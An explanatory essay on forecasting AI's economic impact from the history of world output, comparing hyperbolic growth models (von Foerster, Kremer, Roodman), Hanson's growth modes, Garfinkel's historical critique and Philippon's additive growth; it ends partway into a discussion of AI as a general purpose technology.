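# Using economic growth history to forecast AI's economic impact

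## What the growth record shows and why it is applied to AI

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Estimates go back more than ten thousand years, and over that span GWP has grown faster and faster. Since about 2000, a small number of researchers have used this record to forecast how artificial intelligence might affect the economy. They start from a pattern in the data, propose a cause for it, and ask whether AI could make that cause operate again. Many economists doubt at least one of those steps.

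### Two trends

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), notes that world economic growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. At those rates, output doubles in roughly 2,300, 230 and 23 years. The first tenfold increase in growth took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. Simply extending this pattern would give growth of 30% a year within a few decades, enough to double the economy in under three years. Davidson calls growth above 30% a year "explosive".

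The other trend is a steady growth rate. In the United States, which usually represents the frontier (the countries with the highest levels of technology and income per person), income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, puts the American average at 1.7% since 1820. Electrification and the computer both arrived during that period, but it is hard to see the effect of either on the growth rate.

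The two trends can both hold because they measure different things. GWP growth includes population growth and catch-up growth in poorer countries, while the frontier series excludes both. But the two trends suggest very different futures. Davidson would rely on the frontier trend for the near term, because its data are newer and better, and give the long series more weight the further ahead the forecast reaches.

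For most of history nobody measured output, so researchers multiply a guess at the world's population by an assumed income per person close to subsistence. The ancient part of the GWP series therefore mostly reflects guesses about population, and historians disagree about how far to trust it.

### The growth equation

One equation covers both trends:

growth rate = s × output^B

Here s is a constant, and B, the scale effect, measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate. If B is zero, the growth rate is always s, so growth is exponential and the doubling time stays the same. If B is above zero, the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, which produces hyperbolic growth. "Superexponential" is the wider term for any growth whose percentage rate rises over time. Some superexponential growth is fairly mild. For example, Roodman mentions a 1988 model by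 Ronald Lee in which growth can keep speeding up without output ever becoming infinite.

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a date one can calculate. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so doubling times shrink by a fixed factor, and infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. If B = 1 and the first doubling takes 800 years, the next takes 400, then 200, then 100, and the total is 1,600 years. With a smaller positive B, output still reaches infinity, but later. If B = 0.1, each doubling takes only about 7% less time than the one before, and output reaches infinity after about fifteen times the length of the first doubling.

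The exact solution, for an economy that starts at output y₀ and with t counting the years from then, is:

output = [s × B × (T − t)]^(−1/B), where T = y₀^(−B) / (s × B)

T is the date at which the equation predicts infinite output. Before then, the growth rate equals 1 divided by the product of B and the years remaining until T. With B = 1, an economy fifty years from T grows at 2% a year, and one ten years from T grows at 10%. Infinite output is impossible, so the equation must fail at some point before T, and a forecaster who uses it is guessing how long before T that will happen.

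### The doomsday forecast

Roodman credits a University of Illinois team with first noticing how well this equation fits the long human record. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a five-page article in *Science*, applied it to population. Students of animal populations usually assumed that a species grows more slowly as it fills up its surroundings, and the assumption worked for fruit flies in milk bottles. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist, and his two co-authors thought people might be different because they communicate and form coalitions, while flies compete with one another. Eventually the whole human population is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. If so, the growth rate should rise with population.

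They gathered 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the best fit:

population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

That corresponds to a B of about 1.01. The curve's typical error was 7% over two thousand years that included several technological revolutions. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available at the time, could have predicted the date when the curve reaches infinity to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They also reported that the curve, run backwards, puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

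The decimal .87 falls in mid-November. The thirteenth was von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke. The fit itself allowed an error of five and a half years either way. It is less clear how much else in the article was a joke. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that technology had kept people fed for a hundred generations and would continue to, so our descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They then proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold families to just above two children. The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) but did not fully settle the article's purpose. Rocha, who had discussed the article with von Foerster, takes its larger point in *Prediction misses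 the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) to be that a system able to regulate itself will not keep to its past curve.

The date has now passed. The table compares the 1960 formula's value for the middle of each year with the actual population. The actual figures up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), the 2011 figure from the United Nations' *World Population Day* page, and the last two from the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026).

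| Year | 1960 curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.0 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.2 |

The forecast is still wrong if doomsday is moved to 2032, the late end of the error margin, because it then gives about 31 billion people today.

The table shows that the curve still fit well in 1990, and MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. But population growth had already been slowing while the curve required it to speed up. The curve needs population to grow about 1.6% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s, whereas Kremer's figures for those decades are 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8%. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* (Lehman, Loberg and colleagues, 2021) plotted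 growth against population and found that the two had risen together for 12,000 years, until the relation abruptly reversed in the mid-1960s. Just before the reversal, death rates had dropped while birth rates stayed high, which pushed population above the old trend. The trend did not catch up until the 1990s. Population therefore kept matching the formula for a generation after the process behind it had stopped, and the same could happen with a curve fitted to output.

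### The ideas feedback loop

Coalitions against nature are a vague mechanism. The economist Kremer proposed a more definite one, and most later work on AI and growth builds on some version of it. It starts from the fact that everyone can use the same idea at once. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether ten people or ten million use it.

Kremer supposes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and technology (A) improves at a rate proportional to population (p):

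growth rate of A = g × p

where g stands for research productivity per person. Better technology gets more output from a fixed amount of land:

output = A × p^α

with α below 1, since extra hands on the same land add less and less. The next link comes from Thomas Malthus. When output per person rises above subsistence, more children survive, and population grows until income is back where it started. If land accounts for about a third of production, a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3% more people. Those people have ideas of their own, and the circle closes: more ideas raise output, output supports more people, and more people produce more ideas. Putting the pieces together gives:

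growth rate of p = g / (1 − α) × p

This is the growth equation with B equal to 1. Because income per person always returns to subsistence, output is proportional to population, so GWP follows the same rule.

India and China had enormous populations but, for a long time, low research output per head, which seems to contradict this account. Kremer replies that ideas spread between countries, so the population that matters is everyone whose inventions can reach a place. Belgium, for example, is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) without having invented most of what it uses. Ideas may also get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. Kremer considers a version of the model in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The scale effect falls from 1 to about two thirds, which is still well above zero, so the curve still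 reaches infinity, but later.

The data fit the model well. In Kremer's table, world population was 4 million in 10,000 BCE and growing by 0.0045% a year, and 3 billion in 1960 and growing by 2% a year. Population rose about 750-fold between those dates and its growth rate about 450-fold. Growth was far from steady, since population did not grow in the early seventeenth century and fell in the century of the Black Death. Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another, and those that began with more people had faster technological change and faster population growth. This comparison seems more valuable than the worldwide trend, which cannot by itself separate the effect of population from the effects of other things that were rising at the same time.

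### How the loop broke

The link from output to population was the one that weakened, and Kremer's fuller model allows for this. Population growth has a maximum rate, so once technology improves quickly enough, population growth no longer absorbs all the gains and income per person starts to climb. If people at high incomes choose smaller families, population growth eventually falls.

In the demographic transition, death rates fell first, birth rates followed decades later, and richer societies came to have fewer children instead of more. Davidson dates the break in the loop to about 1880; for the world as a whole, the turn came in the 1960s. Lehman and colleagues link the fall in birth rates to better child survival, new contraceptives, women's entry into the workforce and the growing importance of education. Women had 4.5 children on average in the early 1970s and fewer than 2.5 by 2015,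 according to the United Nations, and two thirds of people now live where fertility is too low to keep the population stable.

Economists call an input accumulable if it grows when people reinvest output in it, as machines do. Labour was also accumulable for most of history, because more food meant more workers, but it stopped being so after the transition. This largely reconciles the two trends, since growth accelerated while more output led to more workers and stopped accelerating once it no longer did. It explains less well why frontier growth then held so steady. Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person grew at nearly the same rate throughout.

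### From the loop to AI

Industrial economies already use output to build machines that produce more output. But machines like looms don't design better machines, so new ideas still had to come from people, and extra output no longer led to a larger population.

AI that could do people's work, including research, would change this. A society could spend its output on chips, data centres and electricity to run more AI systems. Those systems would produce ideas, the ideas would raise output, and the output would pay for more systems. This is Kremer's loop with AI in place of people. It would no longer be held back by families' choices about children or by the twenty years it takes a new worker to grow up. Davidson argues that because the old loop produced superexponential growth, we should by default expect the new one to do the same. But Davidson concludes only that explosive growth by 2100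 is plausible and far from certain, and the same report treats stagnation as a serious possibility because slower population growth probably means fewer new researchers.

This is a better argument than extending a line on a chart, which is roughly what the doomsday forecast did, because it depends on whether a particular cause will operate again, and researchers can look for evidence on that. But it requires AI to replace people very thoroughly, since an economy with even a few essential tasks that only humans can do might keep growing at the pace of those tasks. The argument also requires Kremer's loop to be the real reason growth sped up in the past, and much of the evidence for that consists of guesses about how many people were alive thousands of years ago.

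## Curves fitted to world output: Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's hyperbolic model

Von Foerster and Kremer fitted their curves to population because nobody had a long enough series for output. In 1998 the economic historian Brad De Long produced one that went back a million years, which let researchers fit curves to output directly. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described the record as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them, while Roodman described it as one continuous acceleration with random disturbances. Both concluded that growth far faster than today's could arrive this century, but they disagree about how it would begin.

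### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, calls each period of steady growth a mode. The numbers here come from the May 2000 revision, though a substantially newer version appeared that October.

The simplest way to combine several growth modes is to add them up. Suppose one part of the economy doubles every 860 years, while another part, a thousandth of its size, doubles every 15 years. At first the small part barely affects the total. After ten doublings, or 150 years, it has caught up, and from then on the whole economy grows at close to the faster rate. On this view, thousands of inventions made little difference to long-run growth, and only a handful of changes mattered.

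Hanson needed four such terms to fit the data well. Three of them looked like hunting, farming and industry. The fourth, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious meaning and seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a plain sum to reproduce. Hanson therefore tried three terms and a more flexible way of combining them:

combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

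Here *x* and *y* are the outputs of an old and a new mode. If *a* is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. A large *a* makes the economy switch abruptly to whichever mode is bigger, and an *a* close to zero makes the change very slow. In the best fit, *a* was 2.4 for the move from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry gave farms better tools.

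| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four terms | Doubling time, combination of three |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Average error of the fit | 1.8% | 1.7% |

The best hyperbolic curve missed the data by 10% on average and reached infinity in 2004. Hanson's models fit better partly because they have more adjustable parameters, eight each.

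### A doubling time of two weeks

Hanson forecasts the next growth mode by assuming that the jump to it will resemble earlier ones. In the three-term model, which Hanson prefers, farming grew about 245 times faster than hunting, and industry about 145 times faster than farming. Hanson takes a third example from before humans, when the brain size of the largest-brained animals doubled roughly every 34 million years. Hunting economies grew about 155 times faster than that. Industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, so a jump by each of these factors would give the next mode a doubling time of 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks, respectively. An economy that doubles every two weeks grows 67-million-fold in a year.

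The date is much vaguer. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the new mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Using the number of doublings in the brain-size era instead gives 2072, and another way of counting doublings gives dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson settles for "within the next century", and suggests that computers replacing most human labour might be one cause. The change would be sudden. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

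The doubling time looks precise only because of the choice of model. In the four-term model, the Industrial Revolution consists of two smaller jumps, one of about 15-fold and one of about 4-fold, and the same method then gives a next doubling time of 0.05 years (under three weeks), 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Even a four-year doubling time means growth of about 19% a year, which would be astonishing but is below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. The data can't settle which model is right, since the average errors of the two models differ by a tenth of a percentage point. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), which announced Hanson's first version, forecast a doubling time between one month and four years, within about fifty years. Hanson's later blog post *Testing My Growth Model* forecast that the economy would double every month or faster, within a century or so. All of these versions predict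 very fast growth, but the figure of two weeks shouldn't be given much weight because it is based on two jumps in human history and one in the fossil record.

Hanson tested the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-term model predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000, and the three-term model predicted 22-fold. Output in De Long's series actually rose 37-fold. The three-term model did worse because it put the midpoint of the change to industry at about 2060, whereas the fit to the full data put it at 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time barely changed (6.4 years against 6.3), so Hanson trusts the models more on speeds than on dates. This is a fair result, but the better forecast came from the model Hanson likes less, and the test concerned a mode already under way in 1900, which is easier to forecast than the arrival of a new one.

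The three-term model fits the years since 2000 less well. At the midpoint of a transition, its formula sets growth at the average of the old and new rates. By a rough calculation that is not Hanson's, this implies growth of about 5.5% a year in 2020 and rising afterwards, whereas actual world growth is close to 3%. De Long's series grows faster than standard statistics because it includes an extra quadrupling between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods, but this adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year. The world economy has never come close to doubling every 6.3 years, the rate from which Hanson's forecast starts.

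### Why Roodman put the shocks inside the model

Roodman objects that Hanson never specified how the errors arise. Any curve fits the data if whatever it misses can be called "error", so testing a curve requires stating what the errors should look like if the curve is right. Usually they should be unrelated to one another, but Hanson's are not, since the main ones are swings that last 500 to 1,500 years.

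Roodman also finds no theory behind the sum of exponentials. Taken literally, it implies that the process behind industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and took that long to grow large enough to notice. Hanson suggests a more sensible explanation, in which a new mode can't start until the economy reaches some minimum size, but the equations don't include this threshold.

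Roodman's own model adds two things to the growth equation:

growth rate = s × output^B + δ + random shock

δ is a constant rate of loss or gain, such as the rate at which people forget knowledge. The shocks occur continuously and have lasting effects. Because growth depends on the economy's size, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth and may delay everything that follows by centuries. An early invention has the opposite effect. Ordinary curve-fitting treats the plague as a one-time deviation, after which output returns to the curve.

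Kremer's regressions avoided some of this by predicting each period's growth from the population at its start. But the first two observations in Roodman's data are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine years apart, and shocks have far more time to build on one another over the longer gap. Roodman used mathematics that financial economists apply to share prices, which gives the range of likely outcomes over a gap of any length. To compare the methods, Roodman generated artificial histories with a known B and estimated B with each method. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 with Roodman's method and 0.136 with Kremer's.

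In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman describes simulated histories that all start from the actual output of 10,000 BCE. Output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE in one simulation but is still finite in 5000 CE in others. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. However, starting from the output of 2019, the fitted model gives a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite.

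### Estimates and tests

Roodman finished the paper in June 2020 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, with data that end in 2019. The preferred fit has a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and a median date for infinite output of 2047. The 95% range is 16 years either way, but it assumes that the model is correct. Other reasonable choices of data move the date by decades:

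| Data | B | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE, every tenth year after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Output since 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.56 | 2175 |

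Roodman leaves out the earliest figures because ideas probably spread very differently before humans had language, and uses only every tenth year after 1950 so that short-term ups and downs don't distort the long-run estimate. These reasons are sensible, but Roodman prefers the resulting fit only "mildly". Errors in the ancient data have a limited effect, since raising or lowering the oldest figures by a factor of about 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, moves the date only to 2043 or 2050. The late date for population reflects the worldwide fall in birth rates. The model failed badly when Roodman applied it to income per person, for the world and for France as a stand-in for the frontier. In the typical simulated history, income became infinite before 6600 BCE.

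B is far enough above zero for Roodman to reject plain exponential growth as a description of the whole record. But the model fails one of Roodman's own tests, in which he forecast each observation from earlier data alone. If the model were right, actual output should land above and below the median forecast at random, but it stayed on one side for long runs. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations that started from 1700, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. From 1960 onwards, growth was slower than the model predicted. Growth therefore sped up more sharply in the nineteenth century than a smooth acceleration with random shocks would produce, and then stopped speeding up, a pattern that Hanson's modes fit better.

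### Growth since 2019

A simple check, which is not Roodman's own, shows that the model's forecast started from a growth rate about twice the real one in 2019. In the simple growth equation, without shocks or depreciation, the years left until infinite output are 1 / (B × growth rate). With B at 0.55 and growth at 3% a year, that is about 61 years. To reach infinity in 2047, the economy would have needed to be growing at about 6.5% in 2019. The gap arises because the model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy and does not use how fast the economy has been growing lately.

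The gap has widened since then. On the simple curve to 2047, growth would reach 8.7% in 2026, and output would be about 69% above its 2019 level. At 3% annual growth, output would be only 23% higher. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) puts growth at 3.3% for 2024. The IMF's latest forecast for 2026 is 3.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The World Bank forecasts 2.5% for 2026, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'*, calls the weakest pace outside a recession in nearly twenty years. The World Bank converts currencies at market exchange rates, which gives less weight to fast-growing poorer countries, so the IMF's figure is closer to what Roodman measured.

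If the same curve starts instead from 3.1% growth in 2026, it reaches infinity around 2085. Roodman's median date was already getting later as more data were included, from 2031 with data through 2000 to 2047 with data through 2019.

Recent steady growth is stronger evidence against Roodman's model than against Hanson's. Roodman's curve requires the growth rate to be rising by now. In Hanson's model, the growth rate can stay flat for generations and then change within a few years, so the recent record undermines his fitted numbers but not the general idea of growth modes. This also means that ordinary growth statistics could give almost no warning of a new mode and almost no evidence against one.

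### What Roodman makes of the infinity

Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite, in 2047 or ever. The equation treats inventions as spreading instantly and leaves out limits on energy and natural resources. But he thinks growth's tendency to accelerate is real, because it follows from fairly standard economics.

Roodman's example for Open Philanthropy is an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation people reinvest enough to double all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills double output, and twice the technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. People now have four times as much to reinvest, so they add four units to each input instead of one. Each input goes from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation. Economists avoid this acceleration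 in the usual textbook model by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates regardless of output. The model's steady growth therefore comes from that assumption, and Roodman argues that steady growth almost never appears once every input depends on output.

Accelerating growth can also end in collapse. In another simulation, Roodman added natural resources that production uses up and that renew slowly. The economy took off about a thousand years sooner, exhausted the resources, and output fell to zero. Roodman therefore takes the model's infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable and may be much more likely to surge or crash than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, with AI the most plausible cause of a surge. This claim is weaker than a predicted date and easier to defend, but it still assumes that labour grows when output does, which stopped being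 true after the demographic transition.

### Using the curve to date AI

Some people have used Roodman's curve to predict when very advanced AI will arrive. They reason that the curve projects growth of 30% a year around 2043 and that only very advanced AI could cause such growth, so it should arrive by about then. Davidson, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, rejects this argument as circular. The curve assumes that the ideas feedback loop is running. Advanced AI might restart the loop, but the curve doesn't apply until it does.

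Davidson also worked out how much the forecast depends on its starting growth rate. The model's median growth rate for 2020 was 7%, but frontier economies were growing at about 2%. Going from 2% to 7% takes 1.8 doublings of the growth rate, and going from 7% to 24% takes another 1.8. Starting at 7% therefore skips the slower half of the doublings between 2% and 24%, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. When Davidson forced the model to start from 2%, the median date for 30% growth moved from 2043 to 2110 or later. Starting from 3.5%, roughly the world average over the previous twenty years, moved it to about 2075. Davidson warns that these adjustments may go too far if recent growth has been unusually slow.

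The forum post *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* converts the curve into dates for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But its author advises against using these dates as predictions, and thinks the curve is mainly useful for answering people who say that such a change would have no precedent. Davidson takes a similar view, but adds that the model may give some idea of how fast the economy could grow if its workforce, human or artificial, were once again as large as its output could support.

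## Historical evidence: was the Industrial Revolution part of a trend or a single break?

The ancient part of these curves depends on guesses about population. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel looked into where those guesses came from, to choose between two accounts of the Industrial Revolution. In the first, growth had been speeding up ever since farming began, because larger populations had more ideas, and the nineteenth century continued the trend. In the second, which Garfinkel calls a phase transition, growth stayed slow for thousands of years until a barrier fell or a new feedback loop started, and within a few centuries the economy was growing fast.

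Both accounts predict faster growth in 1900 than in 1500. They disagree about the millennia before 1500, which is where the data are worst.

### Where the ancient figures come from

As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The figures for most of the world are still guesses as late as 1800. Garfinkel recalled that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

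Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Garfinkel's review, uses a calculation to show how much such errors matter. Suppose world population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, from fewer than 20,000 people in 10,000 BCE. That is far too few, so growth must have sped up at some point. But suppose the usual figure for 1 CE is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500. The same rate then gives 100-fold growth over the earlier period, from a plausible starting population of about two million, so growth need not have sped up. Christiano thinks errors of this size are quite possible and provisionally accepts that the data can't show whether growth sped up between the start of farming and 1500.

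Garfinkel ran a regression using the growth equation with population in place of output. He started with data from 10,000 BCE and added one observation at a time. He could not distinguish B from zero until the data reached about 1750, although it was clearly below 1. With data up to 1700, the plausible range for B was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was above zero for most of the record, but this result disappeared when he removed a single observation covering 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began.

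Garfinkel also pointed out a problem with fitting the whole record at once. If there had been no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards, a regression would find a B above zero, even though growth had changed only once. Kremer's B of about 1 therefore mostly confirms that growth is faster now than in the past. Roodman thought this criticism was overstated, because Kremer had also checked whether the model's errors were independent of one another, and Garfinkel's example leaves out the errors. That is a reasonable defence of Kremer's method, but Roodman's own, more careful model failed a similar test.

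### Charcoal, bones and genes

Archaeology provides estimates that don't depend on guesses about world population. Researchers count the charcoal, human remains and other deposits that radiocarbon dating assigns to each period in a region, correct for the loss of older material, and use the totals as a rough guide to the region's population. Garfinkel relied on published graphs for several regions, including China, and did no statistical analysis of his own. Most of the graphs show a short, very large burst of growth, which the original researchers often link to the start of intensive farming. In many of them, population then stays flat or falls. Average growth over the few thousand years around a burst was about as fast as the usual estimates for 1 to 1500 CE, which doesn't fit a steady acceleration.

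Christiano distrusted the radiocarbon series. People who take up farming also change what they build and leave behind, so the deposits could multiply faster than the population. He also found that the graphs looked much like random runs of models in which growth accelerates continuously. And he wasn't sure that "intensive farming" began at a definite time, since researchers might have applied the label to whenever growth took off. Garfinkel was unsure, and gave about a one-in-three chance that the series are no use for answering the question. Roodman, however, called this his favourite part of the review because it suggests that farming set off separate accelerations in different places.

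Garfinkel was quicker to give up on the genetic evidence. A commenter explained that geneticists estimate "effective population size", which depends on genetic diversity and can shrink while the number of people rises, for example when one group wipes out and replaces another. Garfinkel agreed that the data probably can't reveal trends in total population.

### What would count as a trend

Roodman's main complaint was that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether it exceeds zero. Roodman's own estimate was 0.55, so ruling out 1 only shows that Kremer's version is too steep. Garfinkel agreed and acknowledged that his document switched confusingly between the two tests. He then said that, with accurate data for 5000 BCE to 1700, he would call the record consistent with a hyperbolic trend only if the estimate of B were not significantly below 0.5.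 By that standard, his regression is close to inconclusive. Its range excludes Kremer's figure but includes both plain exponential growth and a value only slightly below Roodman's estimate.

Christiano objects that a model with separate growth modes has too many adjustable numbers, because it needs a growth rate for each mode and a date for each switch. It should therefore have to fit the data much better than a single curve to be preferred, but he finds that it fits the period after 1500 "terribly", because growth rose over several centuries instead of jumping. He suspects that people take the modes seriously only because of a folk belief that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were sudden, and he thinks Garfinkel can't dismiss guesswork about population while relying on this kind of guesswork.

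Garfinkel replied that there is no reason to expect a phase transition to follow a neat pattern. Potatoes and maize from the Americas let farmers in Europe and China use land that had been too poor for other crops, and population surged in both places. This one-time event makes the underlying trend harder to see. His reply is plausible, but a transition that may last three hundred years and take any shape can fit almost any data. Hanson also had to allow for a very gradual change to industry.

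### Why Britain and not China

Garfinkel favours a phase transition more because of his reading of history than because of statistics. Most of the prominent economic historians he had read describe a break of some kind. In Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages while coal was unusually cheap, so it was profitable to invent machines that saved labour and burned coal. Widespread work in trade and manufacturing also raised literacy, and eventually research and industry advanced each other. Before coal, nearly all energy came from plants that people ate, burned or fed to animals, which loosely limited how much each person could produce.

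The Industrial Revolution's start in Britain is hard to explain if population drives invention. China was about as advanced and had about thirty times as many people, but historians usually find little technological progress there during the same period. Garfinkel adds that South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history. Bad institutions can evidently hold growth far below the rate expected from a country's population, and every country may have faced such barriers before 1800.

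Christiano answers that a few centuries hardly matter on this scale. In models like Roodman's, random variation could move an industrial revolution by around 500 years, so he regards Britain's lead over China as noise and thinks China might have industrialised not long afterwards. Garfinkel doubts this, because Chinese growth at the time came mainly from new crops and newly cleared land. Roodman defends the trend differently, noting that economists use "technology" for anything that raises output from given inputs, including laws and customs, and that a larger population tries out more of those too. Both defences are coherent, but they make it very hard for any historical evidence to count against the trend.

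### How much the dispute matters for AI

The two sides disagree less about the future than about the past. Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth accelerated in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that they are all over. But he notes that assuming episodes can lead to much the same forecast as his own curve. If Hanson's next growth mode arrived, another could follow within days and double the economy in seconds, which is close to predicting infinite growth, as Roodman's curve does. Garfinkel concludes that history gives less reason to expect an explosion than people had supposed. But he also says that if growth has jumped twice before, a simple extrapolation puts the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. Christiano concludes only "maybe, maybe not" from the long record and relies on actual technology to judge further.

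Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used the accelerating trend in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, he considers how the argument would change if better data disproved the trend. Roodman's projection would no longer hold. Hanson's could replace it and would still give a good chance of explosive growth this century, though Karnofsky admits there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern. The argument that AI could restart the ideas feedback loop would still stand, with less support, because it comes from growth theory.

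This seems right, although the loss is larger for anyone trying to predict when growth will next accelerate. If growth has followed a long accelerating trend, the last 150 years are an exception and the natural forecast is a return to acceleration. If there were instead two breaks in ten thousand years, a third may well come, but the historical record gives almost no evidence about when.

### Growth by constant amounts

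A third candidate comes from the better data available since 1890. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, found that total factor productivity grows by a constant amount each year, rather than by a constant percentage as economists usually assume. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. If American productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was 2.45% growth at first, but half that once productivity had doubled. In 23 countries, ten-year forecasts that assumed constant percentage growth had errors 30% to 60% larger than forecasts that assumed constant amounts.

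*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) tested this more formally. It began with a 90% probability that American productivity growth was exponential rather than additive, then updated that probability according to how well each model forecast productivity ten years ahead. Data up to 1960 were inconclusive, but by 2022 nearly all the probability had moved to the additive model. Data since 1950 also favored the additive model in most of the other countries. China's record was ambiguous because its growth changed abruptly around 1980.

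The constant amount occasionally changes. Philippon found one American break, around 1930, after factories and homes had widely adopted electricity. For earlier years he used British income per person and found one break between 1650 and 1700, when growth first became positive, and another around 1830. He links such breaks to general purpose technologies, which are used across the whole economy. Jason Crawford of The Roots of Progress points out that the model needs these breaks because a single straight line fits long periods badly, and that it is less clear what happened in 1650. The economist Tyler Cowen noted in Marginal Revolution's *Additive Growth* (2022) that the model fits productivity better than it fits GDP.

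If no further break comes, percentage growth will drift towards zero. Living standards would still rise by larger amounts each year, because higher productivity also leads people to accumulate more capital. With population held constant, Philippon calculates that American output would double between 2020 and 2060 under the usual assumption of exponential growth, but rise 59% under additive growth. Extrapolating the steady frontier trend may therefore be too optimistic, even though it looks cautious.

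But the breaks make a long forecast much less certain. In the estimates by Jones and colleagues, with productivity set at 1 in 1890, the yearly gain rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950. Neither of their models could have predicted this, and both models' forecasts for the 1950s were too low. This supports Garfinkel's view that growth changes in steps, but a three- or fourfold increase is much smaller than Hanson's 145-fold jump from farming to industry.

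Additive growth doesn't rule out a growth explosion driven by AI either. It implies that existing ideas don't make new ones easier to find, but Kremer's model still produced hyperbolic growth under that assumption because the number of inventors kept rising. Philippon likewise accepts that a growing research workforce could make the yearly gains grow, and says that exponential growth in services is almost impossible "short of a true AI revolution". However, research effort has increased greatly since the 1930s while the yearly gains have stayed about the same, so adding AI researchers might achieve less than Kremer's model suggests.

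### Electricity, computers and AI

If breaks in growth follow new technologies, it makes sense to compare AI with earlier ones. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI is becoming a general purpose technology like electricity or the digital computer. Such technologies usually transform economies, militaries and politics, but gradually and unevenly, because many frictions slow their adoption. Narrower inventions raise growth for a shorter time. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while people were adopting it. Once the market was saturated, output per hour stayed higher, but the extra growth ended. General purpose technologies raise growth for longer because they lead to further inventions and new ways of running businesses.

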